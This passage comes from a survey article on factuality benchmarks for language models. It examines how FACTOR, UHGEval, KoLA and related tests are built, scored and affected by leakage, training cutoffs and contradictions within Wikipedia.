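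Simple features of wording can also reveal which answer is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six features, including the number of negations, the number of words and the rate of hedging. Without using the question, it separated true from false answers in a two-choice version of TruthfulQA with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of its advantage came from negation, perhaps partly because the correct response to a misconception is often a denial. In HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection, the classifier separated the answers almost perfectly, and a major cue was that the false ones averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

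FACTOR should be less affected by these problems. Its altered completions are nearly all fluent and differ from the original by only a few edits, and replacing one year with another doesn't change the length. Predicate errors seem the most likely to introduce other differences, because changing "became" to "declined" makes the sentence more negative as well as false.

Deleting the prefix, as in the HellaSwag experiment, would not show whether the true sentence in FACTOR can be identified by its wording alone. A model that has learned who became Chief Justice of Nauru in 1985 could use that knowledge to choose the right year without the article. Namjoo and colleagues make a similar point about truthfulness benchmarks, where a language model's success from the answers alone largely reflects what it has learned about the world. Their six-feature classifier would be a better test for FACTOR because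 it has no knowledge of the world and could succeed only through wording.

### Scores since 2023

Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 open models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), ranging from 110 million to 66 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models generally did better. The best scores were 58.0% on Wikipedia (GPT-NeoX-20B), 68.1% on news (OPT-66B) and 55.9% on the expert answers (OPT-30B). The expert set has only 236 items, which gives that score a margin of error of about six percentage points, so OPT-30B may not actually be better than OPT-66B on expert answers.

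All the models scored higher on news than on the other two datasets. The researchers suggest that a news article usually covers a single event, so the prefix may imply the fact in the next sentence. If a report opens with a company's falling profits, a model can assign a higher probability to a falling share price than to a rising one without having memorized anything about the company. Training data also had an effect, as OPT models scored highest on news and GPT-Neo models on Wikipedia.

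Later researchers have mostly used FACTOR to test decoding methods, and they report scores with ordinary decoding for comparison. The scores for the first LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023, come from *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The other scores in the table come from *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026).

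| Model | Released | Wikipedia | News | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | 58.6% | 58.3% | Chuang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-65B | 2023 | 72.2% | 63.6% | Chuang and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2023 | 55.8% | 64.8% | Li and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | 60.6% | 75.9% | Sakai and colleagues |
| Gemma-7B | 2024 | 60.5% | 74.0% | Sakai and colleagues |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2024 | 57.8% | 67.5% | Li and colleagues |
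| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2024 | 63.9% | 75.6% | Sakai and colleagues |

On Wikipedia, size still mattered more than age. LLaMA-65B scored about eight points higher than LLaMA-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from the following year. On news, however, LLaMA-65B scored 12 points lower than the smaller model. One possible reason is that the newer models' training data covers the events in the articles or includes the articles themselves.

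Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. The closely related LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B differ by six points on Wikipedia and eight on news. The scoring rule may explain part of this gap. Li and colleagues used the default settings of EleutherAI's evaluation program, which, according to EleutherAI, reports total and per-byte scores instead of the per-token mean. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the table records how open models of 2023 and 2024 performed.

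### FACTOR and perplexity

Before FACTOR, researchers often used perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) as a rough guide to factual knowledge. Perplexity and FACTOR scores usually agree, but Muhlgay and colleagues found pairs of models that the two measures rank differently.

| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia | FACTOR score on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 46.6% |
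| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 57.7% |

The two smaller models differ by only about nine items on FACTOR, too few to rank them, so GPT-Neo-2.7B had no advantage there despite its clearly better perplexity. GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B differ by about 126 items, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Perplexity and FACTOR can disagree because familiarity with Wikipedia's style lowers a model's perplexity but has less effect on how the model ranks FACTOR's four completions, since it raises the scores of all four.

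### Does the ranking predict what a model writes?

Muhlgay and colleagues had annotators label continuations from two models, GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B, as true, false or neutral, to test whether FACTOR or perplexity is the better guide to factual accuracy in free writing. For each model, they took 100 pairs of an original and an altered completion that the model had ranked correctly, and 100 that it had ranked wrongly. Three continuations for each pair made 1,200 texts. They discarded 14.5% of the samples because the text was malformed or the altered completion did not contradict the original.

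| Model | Pairs | Neutral | True | False | True ÷ (true + false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Ranked correctly | 62.4% | 11.3% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J-6B | Ranked wrongly | 48.8% | 5.4% | 45.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | All, weighted | 59.5% | 10.0% | 30.5% | 24.8% |
| OPT-66B | Ranked correctly | 54.1% | 21.4% | 24.5% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | Ranked wrongly | 55.1% | 2.1% | 42.8% | 4.6% |
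| OPT-66B | All, weighted | 54.3% | 17.7% | 28.4% | 38.8% |

The weighted rows correct for the equal sampling, which is necessary because both models rank far more pairs correctly than wrongly. The last column leaves out neutral texts. For GPT-J-6B, 10.0 ÷ (10.0 + 30.5) gives 24.7%, which matches the reported 24.8% apart from rounding. For OPT-66B, 17.7 ÷ (17.7 + 28.4) gives 38.4%, not the reported 38.8%. Its weighted row also adds up to 100.4%, so one entry is probably wrong. Changing the false share from 28.4% to 28.0% would correct the sum and bring the result to 38.7%.

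Both models wrote true statements much more often about facts they had ranked correctly. This is good evidence that ranking and writing draw on some of the same knowledge, because each comparison is within a single model, so size and training data are constant.

Even for pairs they ranked correctly, both models wrote more false statements than true ones. The ranking compares the truth with only one alternative, whereas a model writing freely can produce any of them. Suppose a model gives the correct year a probability of 0.10, the altered year 0.05, and other wrong years 0.60 in total. It ranks the pair correctly, but when it writes a year, it will be wrong six or seven times as often as it is right. FACTOR is stricter than a single-pair test because it uses three altered completions, but these still cover only a few of the possible errors.

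OPT-66B had a higher FACTOR score than GPT-J-6B and wrote a larger share of true statements, whereas perplexity put GPT-J-6B slightly ahead. This comparison supports only a limited conclusion, because OPT-66B is also 11 times as large, and parameter count alone would have predicted that it would write the larger share of true statements.

OPT-66B's better ranking also explains little of why its texts were true more often than GPT-J-6B's. The weighted figures imply that GPT-J-6B ranked about 78% of the pairs correctly and OPT-66B about 80%. If OPT-66B had ranked only as many correctly as GPT-J-6B, its share of true statements would have fallen by about one percentage point, but the actual gap was 14. Most of that gap comes from the correctly ranked pairs, where 46.6% of OPT-66B's non-neutral texts were true, compared with 30.0% of GPT-J-6B's. Each of these percentages is based on roughly 100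 texts, with up to three texts per fact.

The study therefore shows at least one case where perplexity misleads and FACTOR does not. Finding out how closely FACTOR scores track the factual accuracy of models' writing in general would require the same annotation for many more models, including some of equal size with different FACTOR scores.

### Likelihood scores and generated answers

Research on multiple-choice exams has found larger gaps between probabilities and written answers. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, gave models questions with answer options and compared three ways of identifying a model's choice: the most probable option letter, the most probable full option, and the answer the model wrote. Scoring the full option is closest to FACTOR.

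On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the full option to which LLaMA-2-7B assigned the highest probability matched the answer it wrote for only 26.5% of questions. With the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, the two matched for 71.6% of questions on MMLU and 59.5% on TruthfulQA. Lyu and colleagues conclude that probability-based scores are an unreliable guide to how a model performs for its users.

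Part of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since two guesses at the same question will often differ. LLaMA-2-7B's written answers to MMLU were right only 32.6% of the time, and chance alone would give 25%. But guessing can't explain why the stronger chat model's answers still disagreed on more than a quarter of the MMLU questions.

*My Answer is C* (2024) showed that when a chat model is asked to choose an option letter, its most probable first token often differs from the choice it goes on to state, for instance because its reply opens with a polite phrase. The effect on scores varies widely between models. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the chat version of Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by its written answers, while a Mistral chat model scored about 53% either way.

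This objection applies only weakly to FACTOR, which scores whole sentences instead of letters and doesn't show the model a list of options. The psycholinguists Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued in 2023 that researchers should not replace probability measurements with prompts when a task translates easily into probabilities. Continuing an article is such a task. Chizhov and colleagues also note that prompt-based tests often underestimate small models.

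Training can also improve written answers without improving the ranking. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, researchers trained small models to reply with the letter of the correct option. The models were consistently more accurate when they wrote the letter than when the researchers ranked the full answers by probability. A low likelihood score is therefore weak evidence that a model would answer a direct question wrongly, especially after such training.

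Even with these replies, FACTOR does not estimate how often a model writes falsehoods. Muhlgay and colleagues recommend using it alongside tests that check text the model generates.

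## Continuing news articles

Researchers asked a model to write the false sentences in FACTOR, so these sentences may differ from the mistakes models make by accident. To collect accidental mistakes for UHGEval, a benchmark built from Chinese news, Liang and colleagues let models continue articles freely and kept the continuations that contained hallucinations. They argue that errors written on request cannot fully represent the errors models make in practice, but they left comparing the two kinds to future work.

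### From a news article to a test item

The articles appeared on leading Chinese news websites between January 2015 and January 2017. Liang and colleagues use the beginning of each article, about 100 characters on average, as the prefix. The text that comes next is the original completion. The reference information is everything after the prefix, including the original completion, and averages about 630 characters.

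Each test item takes five steps to build:

1. Five models, with 6 to 20 billion parameters, each continue the beginning.
2. A separate model scores the continuations for fluency, and the three most fluent stay in.
3. Of these three, a program picks the one with the lowest *keyword precision*, the share of its keywords that appear in the reference information.
4. GPT-4 compares the keywords with the original article, labels each one reasonable or unreasonable, and explains its objections.
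5. Human annotators check the labels and keep the item only if they confirm a hallucination.

Baichuan models wrote 67% of the final items because all five continuations in the early rounds came from runs of these models.

The nine annotators had degrees in journalism and spent about 40 seconds on each item. They had to mark as few keywords as possible. In the claim that *Journey to the West* is an American novel, they would mark only "American", because changing that word to "Chinese" makes the claim true.

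### Keyword precision

To calculate keyword precision, GPT-3.5 Turbo extracts the keywords from a continuation and a program looks for exact matches in the reference information:

keyword precision = keywords found in the reference information ÷ all extracted keywords

One article from February 2015 reports that Jiangsu province had announced its consumers' 100 favourite "green foods". In the original completion, 61 of the winning producers sign an integrity pact. InternLM-20B instead wrote that Jiangsu is one of the country's most developed provinces for green food production. The dataset lists six keywords for this sentence.

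| Keyword | In the reference information? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | Yes | Reasonable |
| national | Yes | Reasonable |
| green food production | Yes | Reasonable |
| province | No | Reasonable |
| developed | No | Unreasonable |
| one of | No | Unreasonable |

Three of the six keywords have a match, so the keyword precision is 50%. "Province" lowers the score even though Jiangsu is a province, because the rest of the article doesn't use the word. Like the named-entity error in FactualityPrompts, keyword precision can also miss errors. If the model had written that 61 foods won the title, "61" would count as a match, although in the article it is the number of companies.

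GPT-4 labeled "developed" unreasonable because it found no evidence that Jiangsu was a leading producer, but the claim may still be true. An "unreasonable" keyword in UHGEval can therefore be either false or unsupported by the article.

### Why the dataset gives no error rate

Liang and colleagues started with 17,714 candidate continuations (17,503 according to their appendix) and kept 5,141. In the final dataset, 25% to 31% of keywords are hallucinated, depending on the type of news. These percentages don't measure how often models err, because the dataset excludes continuations with no hallucinated keywords.

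The share of candidates that survived, 29%, is not an error rate either, because each candidate was the most suspicious of three continuations. Suppose every continuation has an 11% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, and the program always picks a hallucinated one if there is one. About 30% of its picks would then contain a hallucination (1 − 0.89³), nearly three times the true rate.

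GPT-4 may have flagged some candidates wrongly and missed hallucinations in others. It found hallucinations in 8,314 candidates, but the annotators kept only 62%. They rejected the rest because they could not confirm the hallucination or because the text was unsuitable, for example because it was repetitive or turned into a reading-comprehension exercise. Liang and colleagues describe no human check of the more than 9,000 candidates in which GPT-4 found none, so the number of hallucinations it missed is unknown.

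### Flagging, choosing and writing

The finished items support the two judgment tests described earlier, flagging and choosing, as well as a writing test. The flagging test has one version for whole continuations and another for single keywords. In the choosing test, the accurate option is the original completion. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests. In the writing test, the model writes its own continuation of the article, which is scored on keyword precision or similarity to the reference text.

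The table shows eight of the eleven models. GPT4-0613 and GPT4-1106 are the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4. All eleven models date from 2023, so the scores apply to an early generation of chat models.

| Model | Flagging keywords | Flagging sentences | Choosing | Keyword precision when writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-1106 | 69.48% | 57.38% | 60.35% | 30.94% |
| GPT4-0613 | 70.04% | 57.42% | 55.20% | 28.47% |
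| Xinyu2-70B | 52.94% | 55.04% | 57.93% | 33.93% |
| Qwen-14B | 52.86% | 50.58% | 54.74% | 32.95% |
| Aquila-34B | 53.62% | 49.86% | 54.29% | 34.36% |
| InternLM-20B | 50.92% | 51.01% | 49.43% | 31.10% |
| GPT3.5-Turbo | 53.72% | 50.02% | 49.03% | 27.74% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 50.80% | 43.87% | 43.59% | 24.53% |

Only the two GPT-4 models flagged keywords much better than chance. Their lead may be partly an artefact, because GPT4-0613 wrote the labels used as correct answers. It was given the whole article for labelling and only the beginning when tested, but it may still have applied the same standard of what is reasonable. Most models did worse on whole sentences than on keywords. Liang and colleagues suggest that the fluency of the hallucinated sentences misled the models.

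ChatGLM2-6B scored 43.59% in the choosing test, too far below 50% to be bad luck. Guessing on more than 5,000 items would almost always score within about 1.5 points of 50%. A possible explanation is that the two continuations, unlike FACTOR's completions, can be about different things. In the Jiangsu item, one is a bland claim about the province and the other is a specific report that 61 companies signed a pact. A model that doesn't know the story could reasonably find the bland claim more plausible, and the fluency filter favours hallucinated text that reads well.

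The rankings for choosing and writing agree only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across the eleven models. GPT4-1106 was the best at choosing but fifth in keyword precision. InternLM-20B chose no better than chance, yet its own continuations had the highest word overlap with the reference text by both BLEU and ROUGE.

Liang and colleagues attribute the GPT models' low writing scores to a lack of Chinese training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 scored highest on the other two tests, which used the same Chinese articles. Keyword precision also falls when a model adds true background that the article leaves out, and models trained on more Chinese news may be better at reproducing its standard phrases.

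They also suspect that Aquila-34B did well because it wrote short continuations, averaging 44 characters. But GPT3.5-Turbo wrote the shortest ones, averaging 39 characters, and had much lower keyword precision. Xinyu2-70B nearly matched Aquila-34B's precision with longer continuations, averaging 51 characters.

Xinyu2-70B came second in the choosing test. Liang and colleagues see this as support for training on news, but Xinyu-7B was also trained on news and scored 50.58%, so Xinyu2-70B's larger size may matter more. Xinyu2-70B may also have seen some of the test articles in training, because China's Xinhua News Agency helped develop both models and the test includes Xinhua reports.

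They also describe the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 as a "seesaw", in which one ability improves while another declines. The later version scored about five points higher at choosing, 0.04 points lower at flagging sentences, and about half a point lower at flagging keywords. The two drops in score are too small to be evidence of a decline in ability.

The scores also depend on which models made the mistakes to be recognised. When Liang and colleagues recalculated the results with equal numbers of items from each of the five writing models, GPT4-1106's score for choosing rose from 60.35% to 65.34%. The order of the models hardly changed, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages.

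### Differences by type of news

Liang and colleagues expected hallucinations to vary with the subject, so they sorted the articles into four groups. The table gives the choosing scores for each group, including the average across all eleven models.

| Type of news | Items | Hallucinated keywords | Average choosing score | GPT4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-heavy (science, technology, healthcare) | 320 | 24.61% | 56.5% | 68.73% |
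| Document-heavy (politics, law, military, education) | 1,242 | 25.47% | 54.4% | 60.19% |
| Number-heavy (sports, economy, markets) | 2,431 | 31.44% | 52.1% | 62.04% |
| General (society, culture, weather, accidents) | 1,148 | 26.00% | 51.4% | 54.77% |

Candidates from number-heavy and general news were also more likely to contain a confirmed hallucination. Liang and colleagues suggest that models struggle to learn numbers because the same number means different things in different stories, and that training data rarely covers the everyday details in general news. Training data probably covers science and official documents more.

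The choosing scores fit this account, though not perfectly. Most models did poorly on number-heavy continuations, even though these contain the most hallucinated keywords, which should make them easier to reject. GPT4-1106 is an exception, scoring higher on number-heavy news than on document-heavy news. The knowledge-heavy group has only 320 items, so each model's score on it has a margin of error of five or six points. Nine of the eleven models did best on that group, but they were all tested on the same items, which may have been easier.

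### KoLA's comparison of free and informed versions

Yu and colleagues designed KoLA's knowledge-creating tasks so that continuations could be scored automatically, without anyone labelling each error. One task uses Wikipedia articles, and the other uses recent news and online fiction. Each has 95 items. Annotators first list the events in the original text. For an article about Freddie Gray, who died in 2015 after Baltimore police arrested him, the prefix covers his arrest and death, and the list includes the charges a prosecutor brought against six officers.

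The model then writes two continuations. The free version uses only the prefix, so the model has to work out or remember what happened next. The informed version also uses the list of events. If the two are similar, the model presumably described roughly the right events without help. Because the same model writes both, differences in style should matter less than in a comparison with a journalist's text. The score is the average of three overlaps:

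score = (free with original + free with informed + informed with original) ÷ 3

Each overlap is a ROUGE-L score, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

A weakness of this comparison is that a model that ignores the list of events will write much the same text twice and get a high overlap between its two versions. Yu and colleagues added the other two overlaps partly to guard against this, but the results for the Wikipedia task suggest that it happened anyway.

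| Model | Free with original | Free with informed | Informed with original | Average | Published standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT davinci v2 | 22.4 | 26.0 | 43.7 | 30.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4 | 14.8 | 19.0 | 37.9 | 23.9 | 48.6 |
| BLOOM-7B | 19.5 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 17.9 |
| Cohere-command | 19.3 | 47.5 | 27.6 | 31.5 | 17.1 |

BLOOM-7B, a base model, wrote two similar versions, but its informed version was much further from the original than GPT-4's. It probably made little use of the events.

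The published scores also contradict the formula. BLOOM-7B has a higher average than GPT-4 but a far lower standardised score. The standardised scores for both tasks fit the three overlaps only if the formula subtracts the overlap between the free and informed versions instead of adding it. In the September 2023 ranking, InstructGPT came first and GPT-4 second. Under the formula as written, GPT-4 would have come 16th of 28 on the Wikipedia task.

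Human ratings do not resolve the problem. Fourteen annotators rated the free continuations from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for consistency with the real world. Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.61 between the consistency rating and the overlap of the free and informed versions. But the averages they publish for 21 models give a rank correlation of about −0.1 on each task. GPT-4 had the highest rating, 3.75, and one of the lowest overlaps. KoLA's automatic scores are therefore weak evidence of how factual a continuation is.

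### Readers marking errors in news text

People can also mark errors directly in the text. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) gave four models the first sentence of English news articles from January 2020 and had them write the next paragraph, of 80 to 145 tokens. The models were two sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3, and Grover, which was trained on news. For comparison, the researchers included the articles' own next paragraphs without telling the annotators which texts were human.

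Under a scheme called Scarecrow, ten trained crowd workers read each paragraph, highlighted the problems they found and sorted them into ten types. Three types cover factual errors: bad arithmetic, violations of common sense, and "encyclopedic" errors, such as calling Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan. Another type, "Needs Google", is for claims that a reader would have to look up. Workers marked more than 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs.

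Larger models and models trained on news made fewer encyclopedic and common-sense errors, but arithmetic errors did not decline further with GPT-3. Workers marked human-written paragraphs "Needs Google" most often, probably because real news is full of names, dates and figures. So a text with few claims to look up may be vague rather than accurate.

The workers were told not to look anything up, so they could mark an encyclopedic error only if they already knew the fact. In an average sample of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, they marked "Needs Google" 483 times and encyclopedic errors 14 times. Of the words that at least one worker marked as an encyclopedic error, a second worker did the same for only 12%. The study is better evidence of which errors readers notice than of how many false statements the models wrote.

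Workers also often marked errors that were not genuine. By their counts, GPT-3 with its best decoding settings seemed to make about as few errors as the human journalists. One of the researchers reread 160 of the marked passages. After adjusting for how common each type of error was, Dou and colleagues estimated that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were genuine, compared with 9% in the human text. If the total number of marked errors was similar, GPT-3 would have made about five times as many genuine errors as the journalists.

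### Reports of new events

UHGEval's annotators had the original article to check against, but there may be no such source when a model writes about a supposedly new event. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, studied this situation with reports that GPT-4o and a GLM model wrote on request, rather than as continuations. Each request contained a falsehood, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts or the wrong date for a tennis final. The researchers extracted 1,337 atomic claims by hand, asked the models to judge them, and then checked the verdicts through web searches.

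Without search results, GPT-4o gave no verdict on 45% of the claims from its own reports. It judged 87% of the true claims correctly but only 38% of the false ones. For claims in local news, it gave a wrong verdict, a wrong reason or no verdict 80% of the time, compared with 39% for national and international news. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, which probably covers local events less well.

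Search results reduced the share of claims without a verdict to 16%, but wrong verdicts rose from 5% to 13%. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 24 of the 165 true claims, up from four without search. Most of the wrong verdicts followed irrelevant search results. When a search found nothing, GPT-4o often guessed instead of withholding judgment, possibly because it treated the lack of results as evidence that the claim was false. That inference is risky for local news, because a true story may have little coverage online.

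## Choosing the source texts

When Yao and colleagues checked machine-written reports, they often could not find enough on the web about local events to tell whether a claim was true. Continuation tests have a similar weakness, because their results depend on what the source text contains.

Source texts in these tests supply both the prefixes and the evidence for judging the continuations. In FACTOR, the same article provides the prefix and the true sentence that follows it. FactualityPrompts takes its prefixes from FEVER claims and its evidence from Wikipedia.

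A text that works as a prefix may not work as evidence for checking facts, and vice versa. The false claim that *Modern Family* is a Dutch sitcom can serve as a prefix but not as evidence. A Wikipedia table of titles and dates is useful evidence, but it has no running text for a model to continue.

Checking free writing also requires broader evidence than a probability comparison, where the source only has to be right about one sentence. A short answer from ExpertQA would not cover most of what a model might write.

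### Wikipedia, news and expert answers

FACTOR's three datasets show how the usual kinds of source text differ.

| Criterion | Wikipedia | News | Expert answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Dense, with many names, dates and places | Dense, but mixed with quotations and forecasts | Dense, but with more explanation and fewer dates and places |
| Rare subjects | Many minor people and places | Local and one-off events | Specialist detail, for example in medicine and law |
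| Stability | Editors change articles constantly | Each report has a date, but publishers may revise it | The text is fixed, but its advice can go out of date |
| Licence of the collection FACTOR used | MIT (The Pile) | ODC-By 1.0 (RefinedWeb) | MIT (ExpertQA) |
| Clues in the prefix | Some | Probably many | The question narrows the subject |

Muhlgay and colleagues could pick test sentences easily because nearly every sentence in Wikipedia and news text contains factual information. With novels or online chat, they would first have needed a way to find the factual sentences. The kind of fact tested also varies by source. The expert dataset tests knowledge of dates and places much less than the Wikipedia dataset does, because it has far fewer circumstance errors.

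Expert answers can become outdated. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US standards and did not mention that this level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024. An expert answer written in 2023, as ExpertQA's were, could contain the same outdated advice, so a model with newer knowledge could be marked wrong.

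A licence for a collection may not cover every article in it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) gathered 186,507 newspaper articles but released only links and metadata to respect the owners' rights. However, linked articles can change or disappear. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) avoided this problem by using archived copies of news articles.

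### Recalling a fact or inferring it

A model can complete an article correctly by recalling the fact from training or by inferring it from the prefix. FACTOR and UHGEval chose their news articles with opposite aims in this respect.

FACTOR's news dataset uses Reuters articles published after 1 October 2021, later than the training cutoffs of all the models in the original study. Those models could not have read reports of the events, so their scores mostly measure inference from context. Liang and colleagues wanted UHGEval to test existing knowledge, so they avoided recent news and chose articles from 2015 to 2017. The training data of Chinese models typically covers major news from those years, so UHGEval mainly tests recall.

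A simple formula shows why the date matters. Let r be the share of facts that a model recalls, and g the probability that it picks the true sentence when it does not recall the fact. Then

score = r + (1 − r) × g

With four sentences and no clues, g is 25%. For OPT-66B on the news dataset, r should be close to zero, so its score of 68.1% is a rough estimate of g. This would mean the articles contain many clues.

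That fits Muhlgay and colleagues' explanation that scores were higher on news because the prefix often implies the next fact. They did not test this, but it could be tested by replacing each prefix with a single sentence that names the subject. If scores then fell much further on news than on Wikipedia, that would support the explanation.

The same dataset measures something different in newer models. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 75.6% on it, but its developer gives a training cutoff of December 2023, so the model may have learned about many of the events. If its g were also 68.1%, it would recall about 24% of the facts, because (75.6 − 68.1) ÷ (100 − 68.1) is 0.235. But a newer model may also be better at inference, and a single score cannot separate recall from inference.

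Low scores on old news are also ambiguous, because a model that fails on a story from 2015 may have trained on it without retaining it, or may never have trained on it. Liang and colleagues argue that news allows a fair comparison because many developers train on it, but the comparison is fair only if the models trained on similar amounts of the same news.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models can infer the right answer without a prefix or a list of options. They wrote questions about news from November and December 2025, well after typical training cutoffs, and put 200 of them to nine models without internet access. The models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% correctly. Several correctly named the CIA as the US agency that had attacked a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers, probably because the agency has a long history of covert operations abroad.

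FreshQA, an older benchmark of questions whose answers can change, was much easier for the same kind of offline model. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on it, which scored between 55.3% and 74.3%. Its questions stay the same and many answers change slowly, so a model can often rely on what it memorised.

### How held-out facts leak into training

Leakage occurs when information from a test enters a model's training data. The usual protection is a *held-out split*, a part of a dataset not used for training. FACTOR takes its Wikipedia articles from the validation split of The Pile, a large public collection of training text. The GPT-Neo and OPT models were trained on The Pile's training split, and the GPT-2 models had no Wikipedia text in their training data.

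A model may still learn the facts in a held-out article from other texts. For example, Donne's appointment as Chief Justice could also appear in an article about Nauru's courts. Muhlgay and colleagues mention this as one possible reason many models scored far above 25% on articles they had never seen. The other possible reason is that the prefix implies the answer. They left measuring how much each contributes to future work.

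The split also keeps test articles out of a model's training data only if its developers used the matching training split. A developer who downloads Wikipedia directly gets the articles in both splits. LLaMA-65B's score of 72.2% on the Wikipedia dataset, 14 points above the best model in the original study, may therefore include some recall of the test articles. The news dataset has a similar problem. Its articles come from RefinedWeb, a collection built to train the Falcon models, so those models may have been trained on them.

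Publishing a test can also put its answers into training data. AI21 Labs posted FACTOR's items online with the true completions marked, so anyone who collects web text for training can pick them up. A model could then learn which sentence is correct without learning anything else about the subject. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by replacing their questions every quarter. A program writes most of the questions, and one release costs about $700.

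### Estimating a training cutoff

Choosing articles from before or after a model's cutoff requires knowing the cutoff date. Developers do not always publish it, and a chat model's own answer is unreliable. Pęzik and colleagues estimate the date from what a model knows. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them, and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have known reliably before the news broke. One asks on what date the actor Adan Canto died.

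A second model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer. An algorithm called PELT then searches for dates at which the average grade changes abruptly. It divides the sequence of grades into segments so that grades within each segment are similar, and adds a penalty for every break. For example, if the grades are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and there is no break, the average is 1 and the squared errors add up to 6. A break in the middle reduces the errors to zero, so the algorithm accepts it if the penalty is below 6.

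The results for six models, all released in 2025 or earlier, show how much the dates can differ.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
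| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

One date per model is too simple. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. An article from early 2024 would suit neither a test of recall nor a test of inference, because the model recalls some events from that period and not others. A researcher testing inference should use articles from well after the last break and after the developer's stated date. Articles from before the first break are safer for a test of recall.

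Refusals complicate the estimate because developers may train a chat model to decline questions about events after its official cutoff, even if it has learned about some of them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of questions in the first period, 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third. A drop in the grades can therefore reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge. If a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can instead use perplexity, which does not depend on whether the model answers.

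Pęzik and colleagues suggest that multiple breaks correspond to different stages of training. That may be true of some breaks, but 11 of the 35 models, from nine different developers, have one on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have all changed their training schedules in the same week. The questions may become harder at that point, or the developers may share a source of web text that covers later events less well. The final breaks vary more between models, so they are probably better evidence about each model.

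### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Even an article that no model has seen can be wrong. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues looked for facts in the English Wikipedia that another part of the encyclopedia contradicts (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). They drew 700 facts at random from a copy dated 1 November 2024. Their program, which uses a language model to search for conflicting passages, flagged 44, and a manual check confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate is probably higher, since the program can miss contradictions.

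When two passages conflict, at least one is wrong or misleading, and a test that uses only one may have picked the wrong one. In an example from Semnani and colleagues, a French nobleman received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. If a model correctly writes 1515, a test that relies on the table would mark it wrong, even though another page supports it.

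This example comes from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also includes tables. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS labels as supported. For these claims, the verdict depends on which article the annotator used. FEVER may have a different rate, but its labels, and therefore the prefixes in FactualityPrompts, depend on the same assumption that Wikipedia is consistent.

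Many of the conflicts are small. In a separate collection of 331 confirmed contradictions, 54.7% were about numbers, and 42% of those (nearly a quarter of the total) differed by exactly one, often in a year. FACTOR's altered completions contain similar changes, so an altered year could occasionally match what another article says.

The rate also varies by subject. Semnani and colleagues report 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. Both figures are above the overall 3.3%, so Semnani and colleagues may have calculated them on a different basis, and the order of the subjects is more informative than the percentages. History articles are probably a less reliable reference source for a benchmark than mathematics articles.

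The choice of language can also affect whether a continuation is judged accurate. Wikipedia has editions in more than 300 languages, and *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that editors write and update them independently. A continuation may therefore agree with the German article but conflict with the English one.

### A true continuation marked as an error

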